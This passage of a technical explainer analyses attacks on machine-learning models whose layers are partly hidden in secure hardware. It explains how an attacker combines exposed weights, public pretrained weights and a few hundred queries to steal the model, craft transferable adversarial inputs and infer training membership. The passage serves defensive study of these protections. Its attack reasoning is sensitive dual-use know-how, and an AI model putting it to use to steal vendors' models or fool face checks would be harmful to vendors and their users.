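The DarkneTZ copy of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 agrees with its victim on only 52% of ordinary pictures, but 95% of the adversarial inputs made with it work on the victim. The two failed AlexNet copies on STL10 classify little more than a third of the pictures correctly, yet 58% of the adversarial inputs made with the SOTER copy and 64% of those made with the ShadowNet copy work on the victim, compared with 13% for the black-box copy. Only Magnitude's two near-perfect defense results on ResNet34 are also strong on this measure, at 6% and 9%.

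The shared layers probably explain this. An attacker creates an adversarial input by searching for a small change to the picture that pushes the network's internal values far from what they would normally be. If the copy contains the victim's own layers, the same change also disrupts the victim's internal values. It then matters less that the two models would classify a normal picture differently.

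An attacker with a transferable copy can prepare an input that fools the model offline. Without the copy, they would have to run the app once for every variation, and each run would return only a label, which doesn't show whether they are getting closer. With the copy, they can see every score and weight, try as many variations as they like on their own computer, and give the app only the finished input. Other customers are also at risk, because the vendor normally ships the same model to all of them, so an input prepared with a copy from one phone should work on another. The 24 apps that Zhang and colleagues surveyed include some that recognize faces or check that a live person is in front of the camera. For products like these, a reliable way of fooling the model could be a bigger problem than piracy.

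The measured rates are for changes made directly to the pixels of small pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks in which someone holds something up to a camera, where the attacker has less control over what reaches the model.

### Membership inference

The rebuilt models also help an attacker tell whether a picture was in the training data. The black-box attacker does no better than random guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Against the five defences, the attacker was right about 58% to 70% of the time on average, and the top of that range is the same as with no shield. DarkneTZ was designed to prevent this attack, but the attacker was still right 64% of the time against it. The victim models in this test were easy targets, though. ResNet18 classified 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures correctly but only 61.69% of new ones, a sign that it had largely memorised the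 training pictures.

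## Why does a public layer fit inside a private model?

Most of the rebuilt models in these experiments contain layers from two networks. In the attack on Serdab, the first four layers come from a public model and the rest from the vendor's, yet the ResNet18 copy classified 78% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly after a short round of training. This is a little surprising, because a network's layers are trained together. Each layer comes to depend on the particular lists of numbers the previous one produces, and those lists follow no common standard across networks.

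A public layer fits if it has the right shape, its units are in the right order, and its weights are close enough to the hidden ones that the rest of the network still works. The shape matches because both models use the same standard architecture, and the order matches because both started from the same pretrained weights. The evidence that the weights are close enough is less direct and comes mostly from unprotected networks.

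### The right shape

In a standard architecture, the public layer has the same dimensions as the hidden one almost everywhere. A typical early layer of ResNet18 has 64 filters, each of which covers a patch of 3 by 3 positions in the outputs of 64 earlier filters. That makes

$$64 \times 64 \times 3 \times 3 = 36{,}864$$

weights, whether the network sorts faces or ships. Filters slide across the picture, so their size doesn't depend on the size of the picture either.

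The last layer is an exception, and the first layer can be one too. ResNet's original first layer has 7-by-7 filters, which suit large photographs. For the tiny CIFAR pictures, developers sometimes use 3-by-3 filters instead, as Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the attack study.) This reduces the first layer to 1,728 weights, compared with 9,408 in the usual public model. A vendor who made this change would have to train the first layer from scratch, and the attacker would have no public layer to put there.

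A replacement layer needs more than the right shape to work. Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units each to recognise handwritten digits. They then replaced one layer at a time with fresh random weights of the same shape. Whichever layer they replaced, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing.

### The same units in the same order

Each number in a layer's output comes from one *unit*, which has its own row of weights, or its own filter in a convolution layer. The units can be in any order, as long as the next layer's weights are in the same order.

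Suppose the victim has two hidden units which, for positive inputs, pass on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its output layer has the weights $(2, -1)$, so the model computes $2x_1 - x_2$. Another developer separately trains a twin that computes the same function but has the hidden units in the opposite order. The twin's hidden units output $(x_2, x_1)$ and its output weights are $(-1, 2)$, which again gives $2x_1 - x_2$, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their answers.

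Now suppose the vendor hides the victim's output layer, and the attacker replaces it with the twin's. The weight $-1$ now multiplies $x_1$ and the weight 2 multiplies $x_2$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the copy returns $-1$, while the victim returns 2. If the attacker instead uses the output layer of the victim's public ancestor, with weights $(1.8, -0.9)$, the copy returns 1.8.

The difference is just as clear over many inputs. Suppose the model classifies by sign, with positive results in one class and negative results in the other, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

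| Output layer placed on the victim's hidden units | What the copy computes | Result at (1, 0) | Inputs with the victim's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | $2x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | 100% |
| The separately trained twin's | $-x_1 + 2x_2$ | −1 | 50% |
| The ancestor's | $1.8x_1 - 0.9x_2$ | 1.8 | 100% |

The twin's layer does no better than chance, even though the twin as a whole is a perfect copy of the victim. The ancestor's layer always gives 90% of the victim's result, so it is slightly off for every input but always gives the right class. Real differences between a victim and its ancestor are not this tidy.

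The same thing happens in larger networks. Let $W$ be the layer that produces the units, $V$ the layer that reads them, and $P$ a table of zeros and ones that shuffles a list. Then

$$V f(Wx) = (V P^{\top})\, f(P W x),$$

because a non-linear rule such as ReLU treats each unit separately. A layer with 64 units can be in more than $10^{89}$ different orders, all of them equally good. Which one a network ends up with depends on the random numbers at the start of its training.

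Fine-tuning starts with the units in the ancestor's order, and nothing in training favors changing that order. Each training step adjusts every weight slightly, so two units could trade places only by gradually taking over each other's roles, and the swap would not improve the network.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on shielded models in their attack on ShadowNet. Their filter matching was right more than 95% of the time. ResNet18 layers have 64 to 512 filters, so guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

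The units in the victim models kept their order even though these models had also been through a lot of training. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 100 passes over the private data, or about 78,000 steps for CIFAR. They started with a learning rate (the size of the steps) of 0.1, which developers also commonly use to train such networks from scratch.

The matching test shows much less about how far the weights moved. A filter can change a great deal and still be closer to the filter it started from than to any other in the layer, as long as it doesn't move towards one of the others.

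### Public models with the wrong ancestry

If an attacker's public model has the right architecture but different ancestry, they would first have to reorder its units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another network as closely as possible, without changing what the network computes. After this reordering, blending the weights of two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 did not increase the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to minimise. This suggests that much of the mismatch between separately trained networks comes from the order of their units.

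It is unclear how well the method works. Ainsworth and colleagues themselves give an example of two networks that reordering cannot make compatible. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger drop in performance after merging than the original experiments did. In a related experiment, *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) applies the course of one model's fine-tuning to a different pretrained network. After some further fine-tuning, the result was nearly interchangeable with a model fine-tuned normally from the second network. It was slightly less compatible with the first model, even after reordering.

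These methods compare two complete networks, but an attacker can't see the hidden layers and would have to work out the order of the units from the exposed layers on either side. This might be possible for a single hidden layer, because its neighbours fix the order of both its inputs and its outputs. With several hidden layers in a row, the units between them have no exposed neighbours, but their order doesn't matter as long as the attacker takes all of those layers from the same public model.

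### Putting a layer back to its starting values

The attack on a defence like Serdab resets the hidden layers to the values they had before the private training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer did something very similar with networks they had trained from scratch. They saved a network's random initial weights, trained the network, reset one layer to its initial values and measured the test error without further training.

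In the digit network, resetting the first layer to its starting values did serious damage, but resetting any other layer had little effect. Putting fresh random weights in those other layers had reduced accuracy to chance. Both sets of values came from the same distribution and contained equally little information about digits. The starting values probably worked better because the rest of the network had developed alongside them, so the units still lined up.

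In VGG networks, the early layers were again the sensitive ones. In ResNets, sensitive layers were scattered through the network and many others hardly mattered. ResNets consist mainly of *residual blocks*, short groups of layers that add a correction to whatever comes in:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + g(a).$$

If a replacement block computes the correction $g$ badly, the incoming list $a$ still passes through. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that the blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated fresh random weights. They suggest that the incoming list dominates the correction in these blocks. A poorly matched public layer should therefore do less damage inside a ResNet than in a network without such shortcuts.

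The errors after resetting a single block were often small:

| Network and task | Error of the intact network | Average error after resetting one block |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

These averages exclude the first block of each stage, where the shortcut can't pass the list on unchanged because its dimensions change. Deeper networks tolerated damage better, and tolerance was lower on the harder task.

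Layers that can safely be reset one at a time can't always be reset together. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all such layers at once, the deeper networks failed, although ResNet18 held up relatively well. When they chose the layers more carefully, for instance by taking every other block, they could reset up to about half of them.

Serdab and SOTER both hide several layers, and Serdab's are consecutive, so the single-layer results don't show that the attacker's mixture of layers works before any training. But the attacker then trains the mixture on the victim's answers, which can repair some of the damage. The attacker also starts with public weights that already do something useful, which is probably better than starting with random ones.

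Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, repeated the resetting test on networks fine-tuned from public weights. Of the published experiments on unprotected models, this is the closest to the attacker's swap. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, then returned one part at a time to its value before fine-tuning.

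The pattern was similar to that in networks trained from scratch, except that the final classification layer was also sensitive. Neyshabur and colleagues expected this because the layer started with random values, as it did in the attack on DarkneTZ.

They also count the first convolution layer among the sensitive parts. This seems to conflict with the success of the attack on Serdab, which hides that layer. CIFAR pictures may resemble ImageNet photographs more than X-rays do, so that the first layer changes less. The swap may also hurt at first, with the training afterwards making up for it.

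### How far do the weights move?

It is tempting to say that the public layer fits because fine-tuning barely changes the weights. The measurements support a weaker statement. Neyshabur and colleagues treated all the weights of a network as one long list and measured the distance between such lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They did this for X-rays and for three collections from DomainNet, a set of pictures in different styles:

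| Task | Fine-tuned model to its public ancestor | Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor | Model trained from scratch to the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 812 |
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 797 |
| Quick drawings | 195 | 219 | 785 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 598 |

On the three DomainNet tasks, the fine-tuned models were four to five times closer to the public model than models trained from scratch were. One would expect this if fine-tuning preserves the order of the units.

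But a distance of 157 could be large or small, depending on the size of the weights themselves. A rough estimate is possible from the same measurements. Lists of millions of weights from separately trained networks are nearly at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. The distance between two networks trained from scratch on clip art was 822, which puts the length of each list at about $822/\sqrt{2} \approx 582$. The length of the public model's list is then

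$$\sqrt{812^2 - 582^2} \approx 566 .$$

The other three tasks give 550, 561 and 570 for the same public model. The close agreement suggests the assumption is sound. Fine-tuning therefore moved the weights by about 28% of their total length on clip art, 30% on photographs, 35% on quick drawings and 42% on X-rays.

These changes are large enough to matter. If a hidden layer's weights were off by 30% in a random direction, its output would typically be off by about 30% too. But some of the change may be harmless. Developers often train with weight decay, which gradually shrinks all the weights, and Zhang and colleagues used it to train their victim models. If a convolution layer feeds into batch normalisation, which rescales its output, shrinking all the layer's weights by the same factor makes almost no difference to the normalised output.

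How far a layer's weights move during training is a poor guide to how much resetting the layer harms the network. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found no obvious link between the two in their digit network.

The table also shows how good a guess the unmodified public weights are. On the three DomainNet tasks, a fine-tuned model was closer to its ancestor than to another model fine-tuned from the same ancestor on the same task. By this measure, an attacker who had the vendor's entire training set and repeated the fine-tuning would get a worse estimate of the hidden weights than the public file. With the X-rays, the two fine-tuned models were closer to each other than to their ancestor, and both had moved a long way from it in a similar direction.

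The change is uneven across the network as well. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the outputs of corresponding layers with a similarity score, centered kernel alignment, which is 1 for equivalent outputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On X-rays, the score between a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and its public ancestor fell steadily with depth:

| Part of the network | Fine-tuned and ancestor | Two fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned and trained from scratch |
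|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| First group of blocks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Second group | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| Third group | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |
| Last group | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

By the last group, the public model's outputs were no more similar to the fine-tuned model's than an unrelated network's were. This fits the observation behind DarkneTZ that late layers are the most task-specific.

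However, the figures for the later groups understate how well public layers would fit in an attacker's rebuilt model. They come from comparing two complete networks, so the differences from all the earlier layers accumulate. In a rebuilt model, a late public layer gets its input from the victim's own earlier layers, if those are exposed. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the units, so it can't show whether they line up. The distances and the filter matching are better evidence of whether they do.

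### Loss basins

Researchers often explain why fine-tuned models are compatible by picturing the loss as a landscape, in which each possible set of weights is a location and its loss is the height. Training moves downhill. If two trained networks lie in the same *basin*, the straight line between them does not cross a ridge.

The straight line consists of all the mixtures

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\, \theta_A + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

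in which every weight is blended in the same proportion. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss along this line exceeds what one would get by blending the losses of the two networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues found generally no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same public weights. On the photographs task, the average test error in the basin that two such models shared was 21.1%, and individual mixtures differed from this by less than half a percentage point on average. Two models trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them even if they started from the same random weights, so the shared starting point has to be a network that has already learned something.

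It is less clear how much training the public model needs. Neyshabur and colleagues found that they could fine-tune from a snapshot taken some way before the end of pretraining without losing accuracy on the new task. They conclude that the public model enters the basin during pretraining and that fine-tuning keeps it there.

Low loss along the straight line between the public model and the victim does not guarantee low loss for the attacker's initial substitute, which takes each weight entirely from one model or the other and so is not on that line. For example, suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $(u - v)^2$, with the public model at $(0, 0)$ and the victim at $(1, 1)$. Every point on the line between them has a loss of zero, so they share a basin. But an attacker who can read $u$ and takes $v$ from the public model gets $(1, 0)$, where the loss is 1.

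A shared basin therefore makes it plausible that the swap will work, but doesn't guarantee it. The resetting experiments are more relevant because they replace whole parts of a network, as the attacker does.

Fine-tuned models don't always share a basin, either. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the public language model BERT on three text tasks. Models for the same task differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the last layer, but some pairs still had large barriers between them.

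In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They fell into two clusters, one that relied on words the two sentences shared and one that took more account of grammar. Models within a cluster were compatible with each other. On a second task, Juneja and colleagues followed the models during training and found that those near the middle of a cluster only became more settled in it.

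Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* within each of BERT's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, and found the units already in the same order. The models' common origin had kept the units aligned, so unit order did not explain why the models had become incompatible when blended.

This weakens the general claim that fine-tuning stays in one basin, particularly for language models. It doesn't contradict the attack, which combines the victim with its ancestor rather than with another fine-tuned model, and the ancestor might well be compatible with both clusters. Zhang and colleagues tested the five defences only on image classifiers, for which the evidence of a shared basin is stronger.

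### Training before partitioning

According to Zhang and colleagues, the exposed layers are so valuable to the attacker because the vendor trains the whole network on private data before deciding which parts to hide. All five kinds of partial shielding follow this order, which they call "training-before-partition".

The problem follows from the way training works. For one training picture, a step changes the weights of layer $l$ by

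$$\Delta W_l = -\eta\, \delta_l\, a_{l-1}^{\top},$$

where $a_{l-1}$ is the list that the layer receives for that picture, $\delta_l$ is how strongly the loss reacts to each number the layer computes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Neither list is normally all zeros. Unless the vendor freezes a layer, private pictures leave traces in it, and dividing the network afterwards can't gather those traces in one place. The vendor can hide some of the weights that depend on private data, but the others go to the customer.

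Zhang and colleagues conclude that privacy-related weights "may likely pervade the entire model", and Li and colleagues repeat this wording in the extended study. They infer this from the success of their attacks and don't measure how much private information each layer contains.

The DarkneTZ results are the best evidence for this explanation. The attacker's copies used no weights from the public model, yet they were far more accurate than the black-box copies. The exposed layers must therefore have carried over a great deal from the private training.

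The two halves of the explanation seem to conflict. If a public layer can replace a private one, private training can't have changed that layer much. But if private training changed so little, the exposed layers shouldn't help an attacker much, and a black-box attacker with the complete public model should do nearly as well as one who has the exposed layers.

The resetting experiments suggest that private information can be present in every layer without any single layer being indispensable. A network often still works after resetting one layer or a few well-spaced ones, but not after resetting all the layers it could spare individually. The attacker on a partly shielded model replaces a few layers and keeps the rest, while the black-box attacker has to do without the private training in every layer at once. This difference may explain the gap between the two attacks, though part of the gap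 may also come from the short training of the black-box copies.

On this view, the vendor wrongly assumes that a model's value sits in one particular part of it. Zhang and colleagues respond with a design that divides the network before private training instead of after it.

### The missing measurement

Attacks on shielded victim models support the claims about the order of the units and the value of the exposed layers. The claim that public weights are close enough to the hidden ones rests mainly on evidence from other networks, such as ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and a digit classifier trained from scratch. These are reasonable stand-ins, but the victims in the attack study were trained for a long time at a high learning rate, so their weights may have moved further from their starting values than those of a typical commercial model.

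Serdab allows an easy, direct test of whether the public layers fit as they are. It leaves the victim's last layer exposed, so the attacker has a complete network before making any queries, and one could measure how many test pictures this initial substitute classifies correctly. Accuracy close to the victim's would show that the public layers fit without further training. If the substitute did little better than guessing, that would mean the stolen copy's accuracy comes mostly from training on the victim's answers, with the public layers providing only a good starting point. The stealing accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report are for copies that have already been trained, so they are compatible with either explanation.

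## How much do exposed weights, public weights and queries each contribute?

An attacker rebuilds the model from the victim's exposed weights, the public model's weights, and the victim's answers to a few hundred queries. The exposed weights contribute the most when queries are scarce. It is much less clear how much the public weights add to them, because no published experiment seems to measure this.

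The table lists the available results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Every copy in it also had up to 500 answers to train on.

| | Hidden places start from public weights | Hidden places start from fresh values |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses the exposed weights** | Magnitude 74.84%, Serdab 78.01%, SOTER 79.28% | DarkneTZ 70.11%; no figure for the other defences |
| **Attacker uses no victim weights** | Black-box baseline 15.41% | No figure; guessing gives 1% |

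The table omits ShadowNet because the attacker has all of its convolution weights after removing the disguise. The black-box copy doesn't start entirely from public weights either, because its last layer also has to start from fresh values.

### The value of the exposed weights

That detail makes the black-box baseline a very good comparison for DarkneTZ. Both attackers have the same query budget and differ only in their earlier layers, which come from the victim in the DarkneTZ attack and from the public model in the baseline. Using the victim's layers gains the attacker 54.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Over all 20 combinations of network and task that Zhang and colleagues tested, the gain averages 57 points and ranges from 31 (AlexNet on CIFAR-100) to 79 (VGG19 on CIFAR-10).

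Since the DarkneTZ copy contains no public weights, an attacker who had never downloaded a public model could have built it just as well.

The attacker still needs the victim's answers to queries. With a fresh last layer and no queries, the DarkneTZ copy would be right about 1% of the time. Using answers without the victim's weights gives 15% accuracy, and using both gives 70%. Most of the gain comes from combining them, so it makes little sense to credit each with a fixed number of percentage points.

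### Public weights and a few hundred answers

The black-box results suggest that public weights and a small query budget don't achieve much without help from the victim's weights. Zhang and colleagues found the same with text. They ran the black-box attack on models built from BART, a public language model, for three tasks with two possible answers each:

| Task | Black-box copy | No shield |
|---|---|---|
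| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 50.92% | 92.55% |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 48.38% | 66.79% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 68.87% | 85.05% |

The first two black-box scores are at chance level. The third isn't much better, because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC have the same meaning, so a model that always answered "yes" would score nearly as well.

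These results seem suspiciously poor. One per cent of the SST-2 training set is more than 600 sentences, and a pretrained language model can normally learn to recognise positive reviews from that many examples. If the attacker really had that many answers, the training probably went wrong.

The image results call for similar caution. Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence, TEESlice, by training several copies of models whose private weights were all hidden. For the models that replaced the ResNet18 victims, they report two attacks with a ResNet18 copy, one because ResNet18 was the public network inside the defence and the other because it was the victim's original architecture. As described, these are the same attack, but the two copies scored 18.33% and 7.78% on CIFAR-100, and 25.63% and 17.33% on CIFAR-10. On the other two tasks, their scores were within a point of each other.

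A single black-box score can therefore be off by a factor of two. If better training raised the black-box score on CIFAR-100 to 40%, the DarkneTZ attacker's advantage would shrink from 55 points to 30.

Some evidence suggests that the public layers are also a limitation. An earlier defence, eNNclave, copies all the early layers unchanged from a public model and keeps only the last part of the network private. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by 34% on average, even though a vendor can train the private part on the whole training set. If unchanged public layers limit a vendor this much, a thief with 1% of the data can't expect high accuracy from training a last layer on top of them. The thief can retrain the early layers too, but a few hundred answers is little data for that.

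Older research on model theft doesn't settle how much a public starting point helps. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They note that starting from pretrained weights can work better than starting from scratch, but whether the copy was pretrained is often missing from the papers, so they had to leave this factor out of their comparison of attacks. The empty cell for attackers with neither victim weights nor public weights is therefore hard to fill from earlier work, even approximately.

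### What the designers of the defences tested

The designers' own experiments are the obvious place to look for attacks that combine exposed weights with random ones. In their survey, Li and colleagues list the attacks that each team ran:

| Defence | Attack in the designers' own evaluation |
|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Membership inference with access to the exposed layers |
| Serdab | None listed |
| Magnitude | Model stealing by retraining |
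| SOTER | Model stealing |
| ShadowNet | Black-box model stealing |

The survey doesn't record how the attackers in these tests initialised the hidden part or how much data they had. A poor copy shows that one attacker failed, but it doesn't prove that the defence is good, because the attacker may have started from poor values, had too few pictures or stopped training too early.

Zhang and colleagues object that DarkneTZ and Magnitude were tested only against attackers without public models or data. This is a serious objection for Magnitude, whose designers tested theft by retraining, because their result holds only for attackers without those resources. The later attack gave the attacker a public starting point, but it may also have used different data and training. We therefore can't attribute the difference between the designers' poor copy and the later good one to the public weights alone.

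The objection fits DarkneTZ less well, because DarkneTZ measured only membership inference, so there was no stolen copy to initialise. Its finding may well be correct for the attack it tested. But the conclusion that hiding the last layer keeps the training records safe is wrong, because the attacker can replace that layer, with or without a public model.

The label "black-box" suggests that the attack on ShadowNet works from the model's answers. Such a test can show that the answers alone are not enough to make a good copy, but it gives little evidence about whether someone can remove the disguise from the exposed weights.

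DarkneTZ is the only one of the five defences with a published result at this query budget for an attacker who combines the exposed weights with fresh random values in the hidden places. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report that result for Serdab, Magnitude or SOTER. Comparing defences can't fill the gap, because they hide different parts of the network. In 11 of the 20 cases, the DarkneTZ copy, with its fresh last layer, was more accurate than the Serdab copy, with its four public layers. A last layer is probably easier to relearn than the first four, so this doesn't show that public weights are useless to an attacker on Serdab.

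### How many queries are the exposed weights worth?

Another measure of the exposed weights' contribution is how many more answers a black-box attacker would need to make an equally good copy. Zhang and colleagues tested black-box attacks with twelve limits on the number of answers, from 50 to 30,000. They plot the results as curves without printing the values, so the exact number of extra answers isn't reported. Larger copies generally did better, whatever the victim's architecture. For adversarial inputs, matching the victim's architecture mattered more than size.

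The exposed weights can't replace many more than 50,000 of the victim's answers. The vendor trained the victim from the same public weights on 50,000 labelled pictures. A thief with 50,000 equally suitable pictures could label them with the victim's answers and repeat the training, which should produce a model of about the same quality.

The lower end is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that black-box theft usually takes tens of thousands of queries, and in Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting experiments, sharing the victim's ancestor began to help a thief only at about 10,000 answers. On these figures, the exposed weights are as useful as roughly 10,000 to 50,000 answers on a task like CIFAR-100, or 20 to 100 times the attacker's budget of 500. A thief who trained better than the black-box attackers in these studies might reduce the lower figure.

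Oliynyk and colleagues caution that the query budget in a paper is usually the most the researchers allowed, and the attack may have stopped improving well before that. They add that a raw query count doesn't reflect how hard the victim model is to copy, and suggest relating the count to the size of the model or its training set. The 1% limit roughly does this.

To get each answer from the victim model, an attacker must supply a picture, and some pictures are more useful than others. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have pictures like those the victim was trained on, those who have related or unrelated pictures, and those who have no real pictures. Zhang and colleagues define the query budget as a share of the training data and don't compare different sources of pictures, so some of the benefit that seems to come from the answers may come from having suitable pictures.

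Their curves also cover only TEESlice and the fully shielded model. No published curve shows how the attack on the five partial designs improves with more answers. Perhaps 50 answers would be enough against some of them.

### Why a good starting point saves answers

Simple algebra partly explains the DarkneTZ result. The attacker can compute the 512 numbers that enter the shielded layer because all the earlier layers are exposed. The score for each class is a weighted sum of those numbers plus an offset, so each class has 513 unknowns. If the victim model returned its scores, every query would provide one equation for each of the 100 classes, and the attacker could solve for the layer exactly after 513 suitable queries. If the model returns only labels, the attacker has to settle for a layer that usually picks the same class.

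A black-box attacker could also try to fit a last layer, with 513 unknowns per class, on top of the public layers. But the public layers' outputs may not allow any last layer to separate the vendor's classes well.

If the hidden weights are deeper inside the network, there are more unknowns and the starting point matters more. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that the victim's output is just a weighted sum of $D$ inputs and that it returns this number exactly. Training on a picture can then change the copy's weights only in the direction of that picture's inputs. After $n$ pictures with random inputs, where $n$ is smaller than $D$, the average remaining error is

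$$\lVert \theta_{\text{victim}} - \theta_{\text{copy}} \rVert^2 = \left(1 - \frac{n}{D}\right) \lVert \theta_{\text{victim}} - \theta_{\text{init}} \rVert^2 .$$

Training on the query answers removes a fixed share of the initial error, and the starting point determines how large that error is. With 500 answers and the 120,000 weights that Serdab hides, that share is only about 0.4%.

An attacker can fill the gap with public weights or random ones. Suppose the public weights differ from the victim's by 30% of the length of the victim's weights, similar to the change Neyshabur and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on photographs. Their squared error is then $0.3^2 = 0.09$, in units of the squared length. Random weights of the same length are nearly at right angles to the victim's, so their squared error is about 2, or 22 times as much. An attacker who started with random weights would need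 about 115,000 answers to reduce the squared error to 0.09.

Taken literally, the formula greatly underestimates the effect of training. It implies that the vendor's 50,000 pictures would have removed less than half a per cent of the error in ResNet18's 11.2 million weights, and that fine-tuning would hardly work. Fine-tuning does work, so most of the directions in which the weights could change must matter little for the task.

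### Intrinsic dimension

*Intrinsic dimension* is an attempt to count the directions that do matter. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured it for language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of adjusting all $D$ weights of a pretrained model, they restricted training to

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{public}} + P z,$$

where $z$ is a short list of $d$ adjustable numbers, starting at zero, and $P$ is a fixed random table that spreads them over all the weights. They then looked for the smallest $d$ with which the model reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with more than 100 million weights, 200 numbers were enough on MRPC, the sentence-pair task from the BART experiment.

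They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension and that larger models tend to have a lower one. In this sense, a good starting point reduces a search over millions of weights to one over hundreds of numbers, which can succeed with fewer labels.

An intrinsic dimension of 200 doesn't mean that 200 labels are enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained on the full MRPC training set of about 3,700 sentence pairs, or 18 for each adjustable number. One per cent of that set is only 37 pairs, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A black-box thief with 37 bits can't pin down 200 numbers, so the poor BART result on MRPC is unsurprising even with a good public starting point. (RoBERTa and BART are different models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

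By this reasoning, the initial substitute should have a lower intrinsic dimension than the public model, because it already contains much of the private training. Nobody appears to have measured this for a partly shielded network. One could run the same procedure on the same task from the public weights and from the initial substitute, then compare $d$. A third run, with random weights in the shielded part of the substitute, would show what the public weights add.

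## Does shielding more layers, or better-chosen ones, stop the attack?

In the attacks so far, each defence hid only as much as its designers recommended. A vendor could respond by hiding more, or by choosing the hidden part more carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that the defences usually had to put nearly the whole model into secure hardware to match the black-box baseline. A later system, TensorShield, comes close to that baseline by hiding a more carefully chosen part, about 8% of the weights in one network. That result holds against the standard attack, but TensorShield's designers report no test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

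### The smallest sufficient share

Zhang and colleagues treat the vendor's choice as an optimisation problem. Let $C$ be a configuration, such as "hide the last three layers". The vendor wants the cheapest configuration that leaves the attacker about as badly off as full shielding would:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\ \text{Cost}(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert \text{Risk}(C) - \text{Risk}_{\text{black-box}} \rvert < \Delta .$$

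The risk is the attacker's result, such as the stealing accuracy. The cost is the share of the model's additions and multiplications that run inside the secure hardware. Zhang and colleagues give no value for the tolerance, $\Delta$, but one result suggests that it was at most about two percentage points. The search seems to have rejected hiding the largest 1% of weights in ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, a setting in which the attacker's copy was 2.24 points more accurate than the black-box copy.

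They repeated the whole attack at a range of settings for four of the five defences. For DarkneTZ and Serdab, they hid more and more layers, starting from the back or the front of the network. For Magnitude and SOTER, they tried seven shares of the weights or layers, up to 100%. They left out ShadowNet because it has no such share to vary. The table shows how much of the computation each defence had to shield, over the same twelve combinations of network and task as before:

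| What the vendor hides | Average share needed against model theft | Cases that needed 100% | Lowest share | Average share needed against membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82.13% | 8 of 12 | 37.46% | 16.51% |
| First layers | 94.88% | 11 of 12 | 38.55% | 68.46% |
| Largest weights | 90.60% | 6 of 12 | 61.48% | 56.05% |
| Random middle layers | 95.42% | 10 of 12 | 60.69% | 42.28% |

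At these levels, partial shielding loses most of its purpose. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that secure hardware computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. If 82.13% of the work runs there, the model takes about

$$0.8213 \times 30 + 0.1787 \approx 24.8$$

times as long as on the GPU alone, compared with 30 times for full shielding. The vendor saves only about a sixth of the running time, even before counting the time needed to move data back and forth.

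An entry of 100% means that no smaller setting passed the test, but the attack may have weakened before the last layer was shielded. For example, a setting that cut the copy's accuracy from 80% to 25% would still fail if the black-box copy scored 15%, although many vendors would be satisfied with it. The steps between settings were also coarse. Magnitude had no setting between hiding 90% of the weights and hiding all of them.

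The tolerance of about two points also seems too strict for such noisy measurements. In the TEESlice tests, apparently identical attacks differed by more than ten points on CIFAR-100, so chance could decide whether a setting passes. The sweep is still good evidence that modest increases in shielding don't bring the attacker down to the baseline, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Why one case doesn't predict the next

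The results don't support a general rule, such as "hide the last 40% of the computation", that would save a vendor from running this search for every product. For AlexNet, hiding the last 39.44% was enough on STL10 and UTKFace, but 100% was needed on both CIFAR tasks. The number of classes can't explain this, since STL10 and CIFAR-10 both have ten. The threshold also differs between networks, as ResNet18 needed 100% on STL10. A vendor who hid the last 39.44% of the computation in every model would have protected three of the twelve to the required standard.

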